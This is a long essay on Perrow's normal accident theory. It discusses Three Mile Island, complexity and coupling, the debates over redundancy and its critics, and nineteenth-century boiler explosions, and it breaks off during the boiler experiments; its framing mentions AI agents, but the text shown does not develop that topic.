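# Normal accidents and loss of human control: steam boilers, chemical plants, computer networks and AI agents

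## Three Mile Island and the two properties Perrow identified

Normal accident theory is a sociological account of why people lose control of some technologies they run. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied organisations, developed it after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and he set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, expanded in 1999). In some systems, he argued, small failures combine in ways nobody planned for, and the trouble then spreads faster than the operators can understand it. Nuclear plants are his main example, but he also applied the theory, which doesn't require a machine to have a goal, to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and power grids.

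AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue an assigned goal over many steps, choosing their own actions and trying others when those fail, do have something like one. We need to look at the older cases before asking whether this makes agents uncontrollable in a new way or only in the way a reactor can be.

### The accident of 28 March 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island had two separate water circuits. In the primary circuit, water under high pressure carried heat away from the core. It passed that heat to the secondary circuit in large vessels called steam generators, where the secondary water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. The secondary water flowing into the steam generators is called feedwater.

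At about four in the morning the main feedwater pumps stopped. According to a review of *Normal Accidents* written for an Ohio University course, the probable cause was a leak of perhaps a cup of water from seals in the equipment that purifies the feedwater, which set off a false control signal. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, but the core still needed cooling because fission products go on decaying and producing heat for days after a shutdown.

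Emergency feedwater pumps started, as the designers intended, and an operator checked that they were running. But they were pumping against closed valves. Maintenance workers had shut two valves two days earlier and apparently never reopened them, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed. Nobody noticed the closed valves for eight minutes.

Meanwhile the pressure in the primary circuit had risen, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open for well over two hours while about a third of the reactor's coolant drained away.

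The control room light for this valve indicated "closed". Perrow's article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) explains why. The valve had failed once before at the same unit, when operators had no easy way to tell its position. Somebody then added an indicator, but to save money it registered only whether the electrical signal to open or close had gone to the valve. On 28 March the signal to close went out and the valve did not move. Operators could in principle have checked the temperature of the drain pipe below it, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the temperature no longer reliably showed whether the valve was open.

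The staff also could not see how much water covered the core, because no instrument measured it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that such an instrument had seemed unnecessary because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff instead judged the level from the pressurizer, a tank attached to the primary circuit that normally holds water below a cushion of steam. They assumed that if the pressurizer had plenty of water, the core did too.

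That assumption failed as the pressure fell. Water around the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level on the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. High-pressure pumps had begun to inject emergency coolant, and the operators saw the pressurizer about to fill to the top. Plant staff called this "going solid", and operators were trained to prevent it because a pressure shock can break pipes when there is no cushion of steam. They cut back the emergency water. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, and the operators switched those off too. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted.

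The accident released very little radiation. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects.

Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's builder, blamed the operators, and the President's Commission that investigated the accident also put most of the blame on them. Perrow thought this was unfair, and he had good evidence from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open there, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo that they should not have done this. The company left the memo unresolved for months, partly because other experts there feared that leaving the pumps on would make the system go solid. The operators at Three Mile Island therefore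 did what some of the manufacturer's own specialists would have recommended.

In Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) he counts four failures:

1. The main feedwater system stopped.
2. The valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed.
3. The relief valve stuck open.
4. The indicator for the relief valve gave a false reading.

All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed device. Perrow argued that operators would have easily handled any one of them alone. The exact number is debatable. A week after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six "human, design and mechanical failures", and Perrow reported in 1981 that the closed valves were not thought to be an important cause. The closed valves did add to the confusion, when so many alarms were sounding that the crew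 had to turn some off.

### Control, complexity and coupling

The people in that control room could not see the state of the reactor, they misread what they could see, and the core was overheating before they worked it out. *Operational control* is the ability of the people running a system to see its state, understand it and bring it back within safe limits in the time available. It is a matter of degree. In the first hours the crew could still turn the emergency water up or down, but they did not know which way to turn it. Perrow also linked control to understanding when he wrote of such accidents, "Being incomprehensible, they are partially uncontrollable."

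*Interactive complexity* is the presence of many possible interactions between parts that are unplanned, hidden or not quickly understood. The leaking relief valve is a small example. The minor leak unexpectedly made it harder to notice that the valve was stuck open, because it gave the operators a harmless explanation for one of the signs, a hot drain pipe. The opposite is *linear interactions*, which follow the expected sequence and are visible and understandable when they fail. They can still be dangerous, and they need not be part of normal production. *Normal Accidents* gives the example of a crane about to drop its load on a boiler, which no one planned but the crane operator can see coming.

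Complexity in this sense has little to do with size or sophistication. Perrow classes the manufacture of fighter planes as linear. He also warns that most interactions in any system are linear, even in a nuclear plant. The systems he calls complex have more interactions of the complex kind than linear systems do.

*Tight coupling* is the lack of slack, delay or substitutes between parts, so that a change in one quickly forces changes in others. The Babcock & Wilcox design was tightly coupled even for a reactor. According to Perrow, its steam generators could boil dry two or three minutes after the feedwater stopped, compared with about 15 and 30 minutes for two other firms' designs. Davis-Besse roughly illustrates how slack helps. The plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity when its valve stuck, and its operators made the same mistake, but they found the open valve before the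 core suffered any damage.

Perrow uses these terms to divide accidents into two classes. A *system accident*, which he also calls a normal accident, is caused by the unanticipated interaction of two or more failures, each of which could have been handled alone. In a *component failure accident*, one part fails, or several fail in a chain that was or could have been foreseen. Component failure accidents are far more common and include most of the famous disasters. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that none of Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes.

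The classes are harder to separate than this suggests, because whether people "could have foreseen" a chain of failures depends on which people are meant. Besides the Davis-Besse memo, there was a report by an engineer at another utility that described much of the Three Mile Island sequence and reached the NRC in 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. Perrow replies that plants produce so many warnings that the important ones stand out only after an accident. That seems right about the operators, who had received neither document, but it is harder to accept for the manufacturer, which had both.

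### What makes a system complex or tightly coupled

Perrow gives eight contrasts between complex and linear systems. The pairs below are his; most of the everyday examples are not.

| Complex | Linear | Example of each |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | An oil tank beside a ship's pump room; a fuel store in its own building |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | One cable feeding a pump and its backup; a cable for each |
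| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | A chemical plant that warms one stage with waste heat from another; separate stations on an assembly line |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Specially purified feedwater; flour from any mill |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker; a conveyor belt |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | A tap that changes the temperature of somebody else's shower; a light switch |
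| Indirect information | Direct information | A light that registers the signal sent to a valve; a valve in plain sight |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | A reaction that works for reasons nobody fully knows; a bicycle chain |

In the second row, a *common-mode failure* is the failure of several parts at once because they share a cause, location or supply. It can defeat a backup that looks independent in the design.

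Proximity, one of the items in the table, led to one of the stranger accidents in *Normal Accidents*. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was travelling up the Mississippi when it grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, and the heat of the room thinned it so that it flowed faster. It leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Hours later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and withdrew, believing that the oil was still giving off explosive gas. The explosions came from three small, nearly empty gas cylinders stored behind the door, which had burst in the heat. No one had designed the cargo to affect the engine room or the cylinders to affect the firefighting, but they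 did because they were close together.

For coupling there are six contrasts:

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling | Example of each |
|---|---|---|
| Delays in processing not possible | Delays possible | A steam generator that boils dry in minutes; a half-built chair |
| Invariant sequences | Order can change | The steps of a chemical reaction; the courses in a degree |
| Only one method works | Alternative methods available | A turbine that only steam can drive; a parcel that can go by road or rail |
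| Little slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Slack possible | A night shift with nobody to spare; an office that can lose a clerk for a week |
| Buffers and backups designed in | Buffers and backups turn up by luck | Emergency coolant pumps; a neighbour's hose at a small fire |
| Substitutes limited and designed in | Substitutes turn up by luck | A licensed reactor operator; a colleague who takes an absent teacher's class |

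The last two rows matter most once an accident has begun. People can improvise a rescue in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they mostly have to rely on whatever the designers thought of beforehand. The staff at Three Mile Island still improvised to some extent, keeping coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a core. One soon failed, and the other ran for days.

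### The chart

Perrow then plots one property against the other. Interactions run from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Chemical plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When it fails, one part's failure brings on the next in a way that people understand but cannot stop. A dam disaster is therefore a component failure accident, however many people it kills. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and the work can wait. A university has many unexpected interactions, but another dean can stand in for an absent one, and the administration can delay or reverse a bad decision. Only the chemical plant combines unexpected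 interactions with tight coupling. Perrow puts nuclear plants in the same category, where he expects system accidents.

The chart has no units, so a system's position on it is Perrow's judgement. Positions also change over time. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate, narrow lanes. It is also unclear how separate the two properties are. In his 1981 article, Perrow treated "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as much the same thing, and he distinguished them only in the book. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that tight coupling in a design leads to interactive complexity. The dam suggests that it doesn't always, at least in a system with few kinds of parts.

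### What "normal" means

Perrow called an accident "normal" when its possibility is built into the system, whatever its frequency, though people often take the phrase to mean a common accident. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes in *Normal Accidents*, where he also calls system accidents uncommon, even rare. He had been more worried in 1981, when he called them "infrequent, but far from rare" and expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years.

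A short commentary titled *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* usefully corrects his wording. Complexity and tight coupling are standing conditions, which lead to an accident only when some event sets it off, such as a cup of water getting into the wrong pipe. The theory therefore does not predict when the next accident will happen or which part will fail first, but it does predict that systems of this type will eventually have one, however well people train and however many safety devices they add. Engineers have found that prediction the hardest part of the theory to accept.

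## Why Perrow thought these accidents inevitable, and what his critics answer

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry started a new training programme and improved the equipment at the Babcock & Wilcox plants. Perrow called these steps useful but minor. He doubted the assumption behind them, which was that people can prevent such accidents if they train, equip and design well enough. His reasoning comes down to four premises:

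1. Every part of a system can fail. "Parts" here include the design, the procedures, the operators, the supplies and the surroundings as well as the equipment.
2. Failures can combine in more ways than designers are able to check.
3. Tight coupling leaves operators too little time to work out which combination they are facing.
4. Safeguards are parts too, so each one that engineers add creates new combinations.

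If all four hold, then sooner or later some combination that nobody prepared for will get past the safeguards, even in a well-run plant.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. With 100 parts, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. With 1,000 parts, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. An engineer who checked one triple a minute for eight hours a day would need most of a year for the smaller system and more than 900 years for the larger one.

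These numbers overstate the problem, because most parts of a plant have no effect on one another. For example, designers don't need to check what happens when a canteen light and a coolant pump fail together. In a linear system, they can rule out nearly all combinations of failures this way. Interactive complexity makes this unreliable, because parts that look separate may share a cable or a wall.

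In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer explains that engineers can safely ignore a single billion-to-one coincidence, but a large plant may offer billions of opportunities for such coincidences. With exactly a billion independent opportunities, the probability of at least one coincidence is about 63 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures for any plant, so this calculation is a reason to take the argument seriously but is of little use as a forecast.

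### The dilemma over who decides

Perrow did not think better organisation would solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite arrangements. In a tightly coupled system, an action in one place quickly affects the rest, so someone who can see the whole system should make the decisions and everyone else should carry them out promptly. In a complex system, trouble starts with small, odd signs that only the people near the equipment are likely to understand, so they need the freedom to act on their own judgement. A nuclear plant needs both at once, which Perrow calls difficult and perhaps impossible in *Accidents, Normal*. He found that risky systems were usually too centralised, which suited their designers and managers, though he granted that fast central responses had advantages.

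*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from aviation. A pilot who sees danger on the runway should abandon the landing and climb away, and has no time to ask permission. At some busy airports, however, pilots who did this came too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. They knew most about the danger ahead but very little about the other aircraft. The engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-authors would leave the decision with the pilot and change the procedures or the runways so that climbing away is safe. Perrow also thought redesign was the only real solution, but he expected it to be massive and to make the system less efficient.

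Three Mile Island suggests that a fresh view of the problem matters too, along with knowledge of the whole system and closeness to the equipment. According to Perrow, the rest of the core might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. That person had not spent that time believing that the reactor had too much water.

### Why backups disappoint

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts through *redundancy*, which means providing more parts than the job needs so that one can take over from another. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails 1 per cent of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 times.

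Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a common cause that disables both, such as a flood. The shared failures have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures are independent, and they coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. Together that makes about 0.00108, or once in 925 times, which is eleven times worse than the first estimate. The same method works for other numbers of pumps:

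| Backup pumps | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The second pump is still worth having, but the third adds almost nothing, because shared failures make up nearly all of the remaining risk. Dulac and colleagues give a real case from the 1980s, when a Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs of every engine.

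Perrow also held that a safeguard can cause an accident. The standard example is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1959, as Touran (2022) recounts, engineers fitted pieces of zirconium, a metal, to a cone-shaped guide below the core as a precaution against a complete loss of coolant. One piece later broke off. In 1966 the operators noticed odd temperatures, moved some of the fuel to investigate, and raised the power on 5 October. Radiation alarms sounded, and they shut the reactor down. The loose metal had blocked about 97 per cent of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, nearly 40 per cent of one assembly and about 25 per cent of the other had melted.

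Fermi is good evidence that a safety device can cause the kind of damage it was meant to prevent. It is weaker evidence about redundancy, since the zirconium was not a duplicate of anything. It may not count as a system accident either, because it resulted mostly from one broken part. A NASA experimental aircraft is better evidence about redundancy. NASA gave it two versions of its computer-based control system, and extra software to manage them. Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, reports that every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra software, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

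The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument from machines to people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three mechanisms:

- **Common-mode error.** One of the new guards may be working for the thieves, and one insider can sometimes defeat the whole system. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being an insider (an invented figure), ten guards give about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one, and twenty give about 18 per cent.
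- **Social shirking.** Each guard pays less attention because others are watching.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel well protected take more risks. Leveson and colleagues see this in the *Challenger* launch, where managers partly relied on a second seal if the first failed in the cold. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, added guards to a computer simulation of a simple security system. Common-mode errors could make the system less secure, and shirking made the effect worse, but overcompensation did not make it backfire. The simulation shows that the common-mode mechanism is coherent, but not how often real guards behave this way. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that it is a mistake to treat guards like spare machine parts that have no effect on one another's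 performance. He thought the same problem arises almost anywhere managers decide how many people to put on a safety task.

### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident at all?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins has been Perrow's most persistent critic. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) he argued that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its terms too loosely to make clear which ones, and is of little use for policy. Later, in *Issues in safety science*, he wrote that it "fails to explain any real accident".

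The complaint about scope does little to weaken Perrow's theory. He always said that system accidents were a small minority, and Downer answers Hopkins that a theory of a small class of unavoidable accidents is still worth having, provided nobody uses it to explain the rest. The complaint about definitions is harder to answer because, as the Davis-Besse memo showed, whether people could have foreseen an accident depends on which people we mean.

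Hopkins's most damaging argument is that Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island, was not a normal accident. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argued that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain it. He added that this explanation takes the blame off the operators just as well as Perrow's does.

A lot of evidence supports him, beginning with that memo. According to BTW Media, the President's Commission also found faults well beyond the operators, in the control room's design, the procedures, the training, the management, the exchange of experience between plants and the NRC's own regulation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists learning from experience as one of the main themes of the commission's recommendations.

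Perrow can reply that such findings rely on hindsight. In *Accidents, Normal*, he writes that investigators blame conditions they find at a plant after an accident, but don't visit plants that had the same conditions and no accident. An unanswered memo would explain much less about Three Mile Island if most manufacturers had many of them. Settling this would require counting unanswered memos at firms where nothing went wrong.

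Perrow can also argue that better management would only have postponed an accident. In the same entry he concedes that people at every level of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he says the "more alarming possibility" was that one would have come eventually even if they had. This is a fair point about reactors in general, but his concession makes Three Mile Island a poor example of the purest kind of system accident, which he describes a few pages later as one in which "no one did anything seriously wrong".

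Hopkins seems to be right about the accident itself. If the manufacturer had acted on the memo, the operators would probably have left the emergency water on. This does not refute the general claim, because it rules out only one of very many possible combinations of failures, but it does mean the claim needs support from somewhere other than Three Mile Island.

In his 1993 study of near misses with American nuclear weapons, Sagan added two further reasons to expect accidents: people in organisations can think through only a limited amount, and groups inside them protect their own interests, sometimes at the expense of learning from mistakes. Perrow welcomed both additions. Hopkins objected that revisions of this kind replace the theory instead of expanding it, and he has a point. If accidents are inevitable because groups protect their own interests, the cause is no longer the complexity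 and coupling of the technology, and a loosely coupled organisation might have accidents for the same reason.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, and they agree with most of what Perrow wrote about redundancy. But they object that he treats redundancy as if it were the only way to make a system safer, when they consider it one of the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, separate parts that affect each other, or fit an interlock, which is a device that physically blocks an action until it is safe. Even giving two connectors different shapes prevents errors, because nobody can plug in the wrong one. Several of these measures also make the system simpler.

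This description of Perrow is not quite fair. In *Accidents, Normal* he proposes abandoning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, scaling them back sharply, or redesigning them completely to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He mentions Canadian reactors that were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, though far less efficient. He also notes that the jet engine is less complex, in his sense, than the piston engine it replaced. His pessimism was mostly about whether owners would pay for safer designs when the dangerous ones produced more. Dulac and colleagues are closer to him on this point than either side admits, since they also say that engineers choose complex, tightly coupled designs because these often do more and run more efficiently.

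More fundamentally, Leveson questions whether designers need to check combinations of failures at all. Her 2004 article treats safety as a matter of control. Designers begin with the dangerous states a system could get into, such as a reactor running without enough cooling. They turn each into a *safety constraint*, a rule about what must always or never happen. Then they make sure that something or somebody, such as a valve, computer, manager or regulator, enforces it and has the information and means to do so. In this model, which Leveson calls STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when enforcement is inadequate, even if every part is working.

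She illustrates this with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst, which speeds up the reaction, and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all its settings unchanged if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the settings. By coincidence, the catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through a relief valve.

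Every component involved, including the software, had worked as specified. Leveson calls this a system accident, although it falls outside Perrow's definition, which requires at least two failures. In one way the example is more worrying than anything Perrow describes, because it means that a system can be unsafe even if all its parts work perfectly.

The case is also encouraging, because nobody had to think of the gearbox to prevent the accident. An interlock that kept the catalyst out until the cooling water was at full flow would have stopped it, along with every other sequence that ended with catalyst and too little water. A plant may have millions of combinations of failures, but many of them lead to the same few dangerous states. Dulac and colleagues similarly point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing everything that might sink the ship.

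This is the best answer to Perrow's argument from numbers, and it also weakens his premise about safeguards. An interlock adds new interactions, as he says, but it may remove far more. The Fermi reactor shows that the opposite can happen, so engineers have to judge each safeguard separately.

Perrow could again point to Three Mile Island in reply. Everyone there knew that water must cover the core, but the operators broke that constraint while enforcing another, that the system must not go solid. A STAMP analyst could correctly say that the operators had poor feedback and conflicting constraints, but after any accident an analyst can find some constraint that nobody enforced. Leveson's model is therefore useful for designing systems, but it doesn't prove that better design could have prevented every accident.

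Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow's chart. He puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which is much lower on the chart, has a terrible safety record. The mining comparison doesn't count against Perrow's theory, because the theory concerns system accidents and he regards the typical mining disaster as a component failure accident. Leveson and colleagues also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous members of the supposedly safe category of manufacturing, but Perrow listed chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

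Their objection to placing whole industries on the chart is stronger. Coupling is a property of a particular design, and reactors of different designs may differ greatly. They suggest that Perrow missed this because American nuclear plants had long followed one basic design. They also say that comparing risk makes sense only between systems with similar hazards, since confusion in a bakery does not threaten the same harm as confusion in a refinery.

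### When the engineers' knowledge is wrong

Hopkins and Leveson think Perrow calls too many accidents unavoidable, while Downer thinks he calls too few. Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737. On 28 April 1988, it was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when eighteen feet of its fuselage tore away, leaving first-class passengers strapped into their seats in the open air. The pilots landed safely, but a flight attendant had died.

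Boeing's engineers had planned for ruptures by dividing the aluminium skin into panels ten inches square, with straps around each to redirect a crack, so that a torn panel would flap open and let the pressure out gently. The design allowed for tears up to 40 inches long. To test it, they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, equivalent to twice its intended life, and found no major cracks.

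The aircraft in Hawaii had a different history from the one in the laboratory. It was nineteen years old, the bonding between its metal sheets was faulty, and salt water had got in and corroded them. Tiny cracks formed beside the rivets. Engineers knew that such cracks occurred but believed they grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. Instead, a row of them suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop.

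Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, an accident caused by a belief about a technology that was reasonable beforehand but turned out to be false. He argues that tests can't rule out such beliefs, because every test has to omit most of the world and engineers rely on their existing theories to decide what to omit. Boeing's engineers mistakenly believed that the number of pressurisations determined how a fuselage aged, so they tested the effect of pressurisations and left out salt, time and bad glue.

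By Perrow's definitions, Aloha 243 was a component failure accident and so preventable in principle. Downer says it was as unavoidable as any system accident, although it involved no unlikely combination of small failures. Novelty makes epistemic accidents more likely, and they also recur. He suggests that if the plant at Three Mile Island ran unchanged for ten thousand years, the same coincidence of valves and lights might never happen again. But if Flight 243 had landed safely, another old 737 would probably have broken up soon afterwards. In 1954, two Comet airliners broke up from metal fatigue within four months of each other, because investigators could not find the cause of the first loss in time to prevent the second.

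It is debatable how innocent the mistake was in Hawaii. The official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance programme, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had imperfections that led to cracks. Downer answers that inspectors could look straight at the cracks without knowing what they meant. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), he admits a similar difficulty with the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The sea wall there was too low because its designers underestimated the largest possible earthquake. They had used the best seismology of their day, but the science arguably advanced before the tsunami, and the operators could have rebuilt the defences. Even if the original estimate was reasonable, failing to recheck it could have been negligent.

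Downer offers his idea as a complement to Perrow's, and it adds another set of accidents that nobody could have prevented. But it gives more reason for hope than Perrow's theory. Engineers learn little from a chance combination of stuck valves, whereas after the Aloha accident they changed how they inspected ageing aircraft, and Downer says no similar accident has happened since. If he is right, a design that people keep for decades and study after each failure should become steadily safer.

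### Can anyone test "inevitable"?

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons to think the theory can't be falsified. A plant's safe record can't disprove it, however long, because the accident may come next year. And whether an accident counts as a system accident depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. At Aloha, one thing failed if the system was only the fuselage, but several failures interacted if it also included the airline's inspections and the factory's bonding process. Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory, arguing that even if it is a truism, people go on building things as if it were false.

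In a footnote to *Normal Accidents* that Leveson and colleagues quote at length, Perrow himself admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. In that case, his chart would match the accidents whether or not the theory was true. He called this a "possible circularity" and said that a proper test would need new systems and more rigorous concepts.

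The word "inevitable" also means very little without a rate, because anything with a fixed chance of happening each year becomes almost certain over enough years. If 100 reactors run for 30 years and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a system accident per year, the chance of at least one accident is about 95 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, it is about 3 per cent. Perrow's four premises are compatible with either figure, but the difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to build the reactors.

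The premises do not guarantee an accident even in unlimited time, because people can change the system. If the chance of an accident is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever having one stays below 2 per cent. Real plants may not improve that fast, but Perrow accepted that they improve. In *Accidents, Normal* he writes that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become more linear, more loosely coupled or both, and that nuclear plants might do so in time. He worried more that new risky systems were appearing and that existing ones were getting bigger.

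A more modest, testable version of the theory is that, among systems with similar hazards, those that are more complex and more tightly coupled should have more system accidents. To test this, researchers need to measure complexity and coupling before looking at the accident record, and a few have tried.

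## Steam boilers: explosion records and early experiments

Steam boilers offer an older and rougher test of Perrow's theory. They exploded often in the nineteenth century, and engineers kept long lists of the explosions and their causes. The engineers wrote a century before Perrow, so his theory could not have influenced how they classified the accidents. In the 1830s a few investigators also burst boilers on purpose to find out why boilers in use exploded.

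A boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire heats water to make steam. Most mid-nineteenth-century builders riveted iron plates into a cylinder and put the fire underneath it or in a tube running through the water. A weight or spring held a safety valve shut until the pressure rose too high, and a pump supplied fresh water.

### How a boiler bursts

Most of the danger in a steam boiler comes from the hot water rather than the steam above it. Water in an open pan boils at 100°C, but in a boiler at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure, it stays liquid up to 180°C. If the boiler tears open and the pressure drops, the water is 80 degrees too hot to remain liquid. Part of it immediately turns to steam (called flashing), which cools the rest to 100°C.

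Standard steam tables show how much of the water flashes into steam. A kilogram of water holds about 763 kilojoules of heat at 180°C (counting from freezing point) and 419 at 100°C, so it releases 344 kilojoules in cooling to 100°C. Turning a kilogram of water at 100°C into steam takes 2,257 kilojoules, so about 15 per cent of the water (344 ÷ 2,257) flashes.

That may sound modest, but the kilogram of water filled only 1.13 litres before the tear, and its 0.15 kilograms of steam need about 255 litres afterwards. The contents expand roughly 225 times. (A real burst makes slightly less steam, because some of the energy goes into throwing the boiler about.)

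The engineer Edward Marten described how a boiler explosion develops in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872). It starts with a single tear, often along a weak seam. The tear upsets the balance of forces in the shell, so the remaining pressure rips the metal more easily, and water flashing into steam keeps that pressure up. Marten compared this to gunpowder, which burns slowly enough to keep pushing a bullet along the barrel. He estimated that a cubic foot of water at 60 pounds per square inch had the explosive effect of about one pound of gunpowder. A boiler that burst at Dudley in March 1866 worked at that pressure and was 36 feet long and 5½ feet across. If it was two-thirds full, it held the equivalent of more than 500 pounds of gunpowder. Pieces of it landed about 100 yards away, but nobody was hurt.

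Once a boiler starts to tear open, nobody can intervene. A safety valve is only a few inches wide and can release steam about as fast as a fire makes it, far slower than the hot water flashes into steam. By Perrow's definition, this is extremely tight coupling.

However, the coupling is only that tight at the very end. At Aberaman in Wales, two boilers exploded together in 1864, about eight years after their owners began feeding them corrosive water from iron mines. People had watched the corrosion for years but thought it harmless, so they didn't know they were losing control while they still had plenty of time to regain it.

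### What the Franklin Institute tested

James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and one of their boilers exploded at Greenwich in September 1803. The historian Richard Hills, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), says that the boy trained to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve.

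The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Leveson (1992) reports this figure in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, which IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021. Leveson argues that engineers quickly learned how steam behaved in the engine but understood little about what happened in the boiler.

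Some engineers thought boilers exploded because steam could break down into its component gases and detonate. Others blamed water that touched overheated metal and turned to steam faster than any valve could release it. Steamboat men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler.

In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, began to investigate boiler explosions. The US Treasury agreed to pay for experiments, at an estimated cost of $1,500. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the federal government had never before funded private research.

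The investigators built two small boilers. One was a glass cylinder with brass ends, 14 inches long and 8 inches across, which let them compare the true water level with the level on the gauge. The other was iron, 3 feet long and 1 foot across, inside a brick furnace. Both had thermometers for the steam and the water.

The experimenters first tested the idea that adding water to an overheated boiler produces a burst of steam. The pressure fell, and it fell further when they added more water.

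Marten had evidence from full-sized boilers, which mattered because a result from a vessel a foot wide may not apply to one six feet wide. In one case, an automatic water supply stuck until a large upright boiler was nearly empty, then freed itself and poured in cold water. The plates buckled and the seams leaked, but the boiler did not explode. Other people had deliberately filled red-hot boilers with cold water, with the same result. Low water is still dangerous, because metal with no water against it can soften until it gives way under normal pressure.

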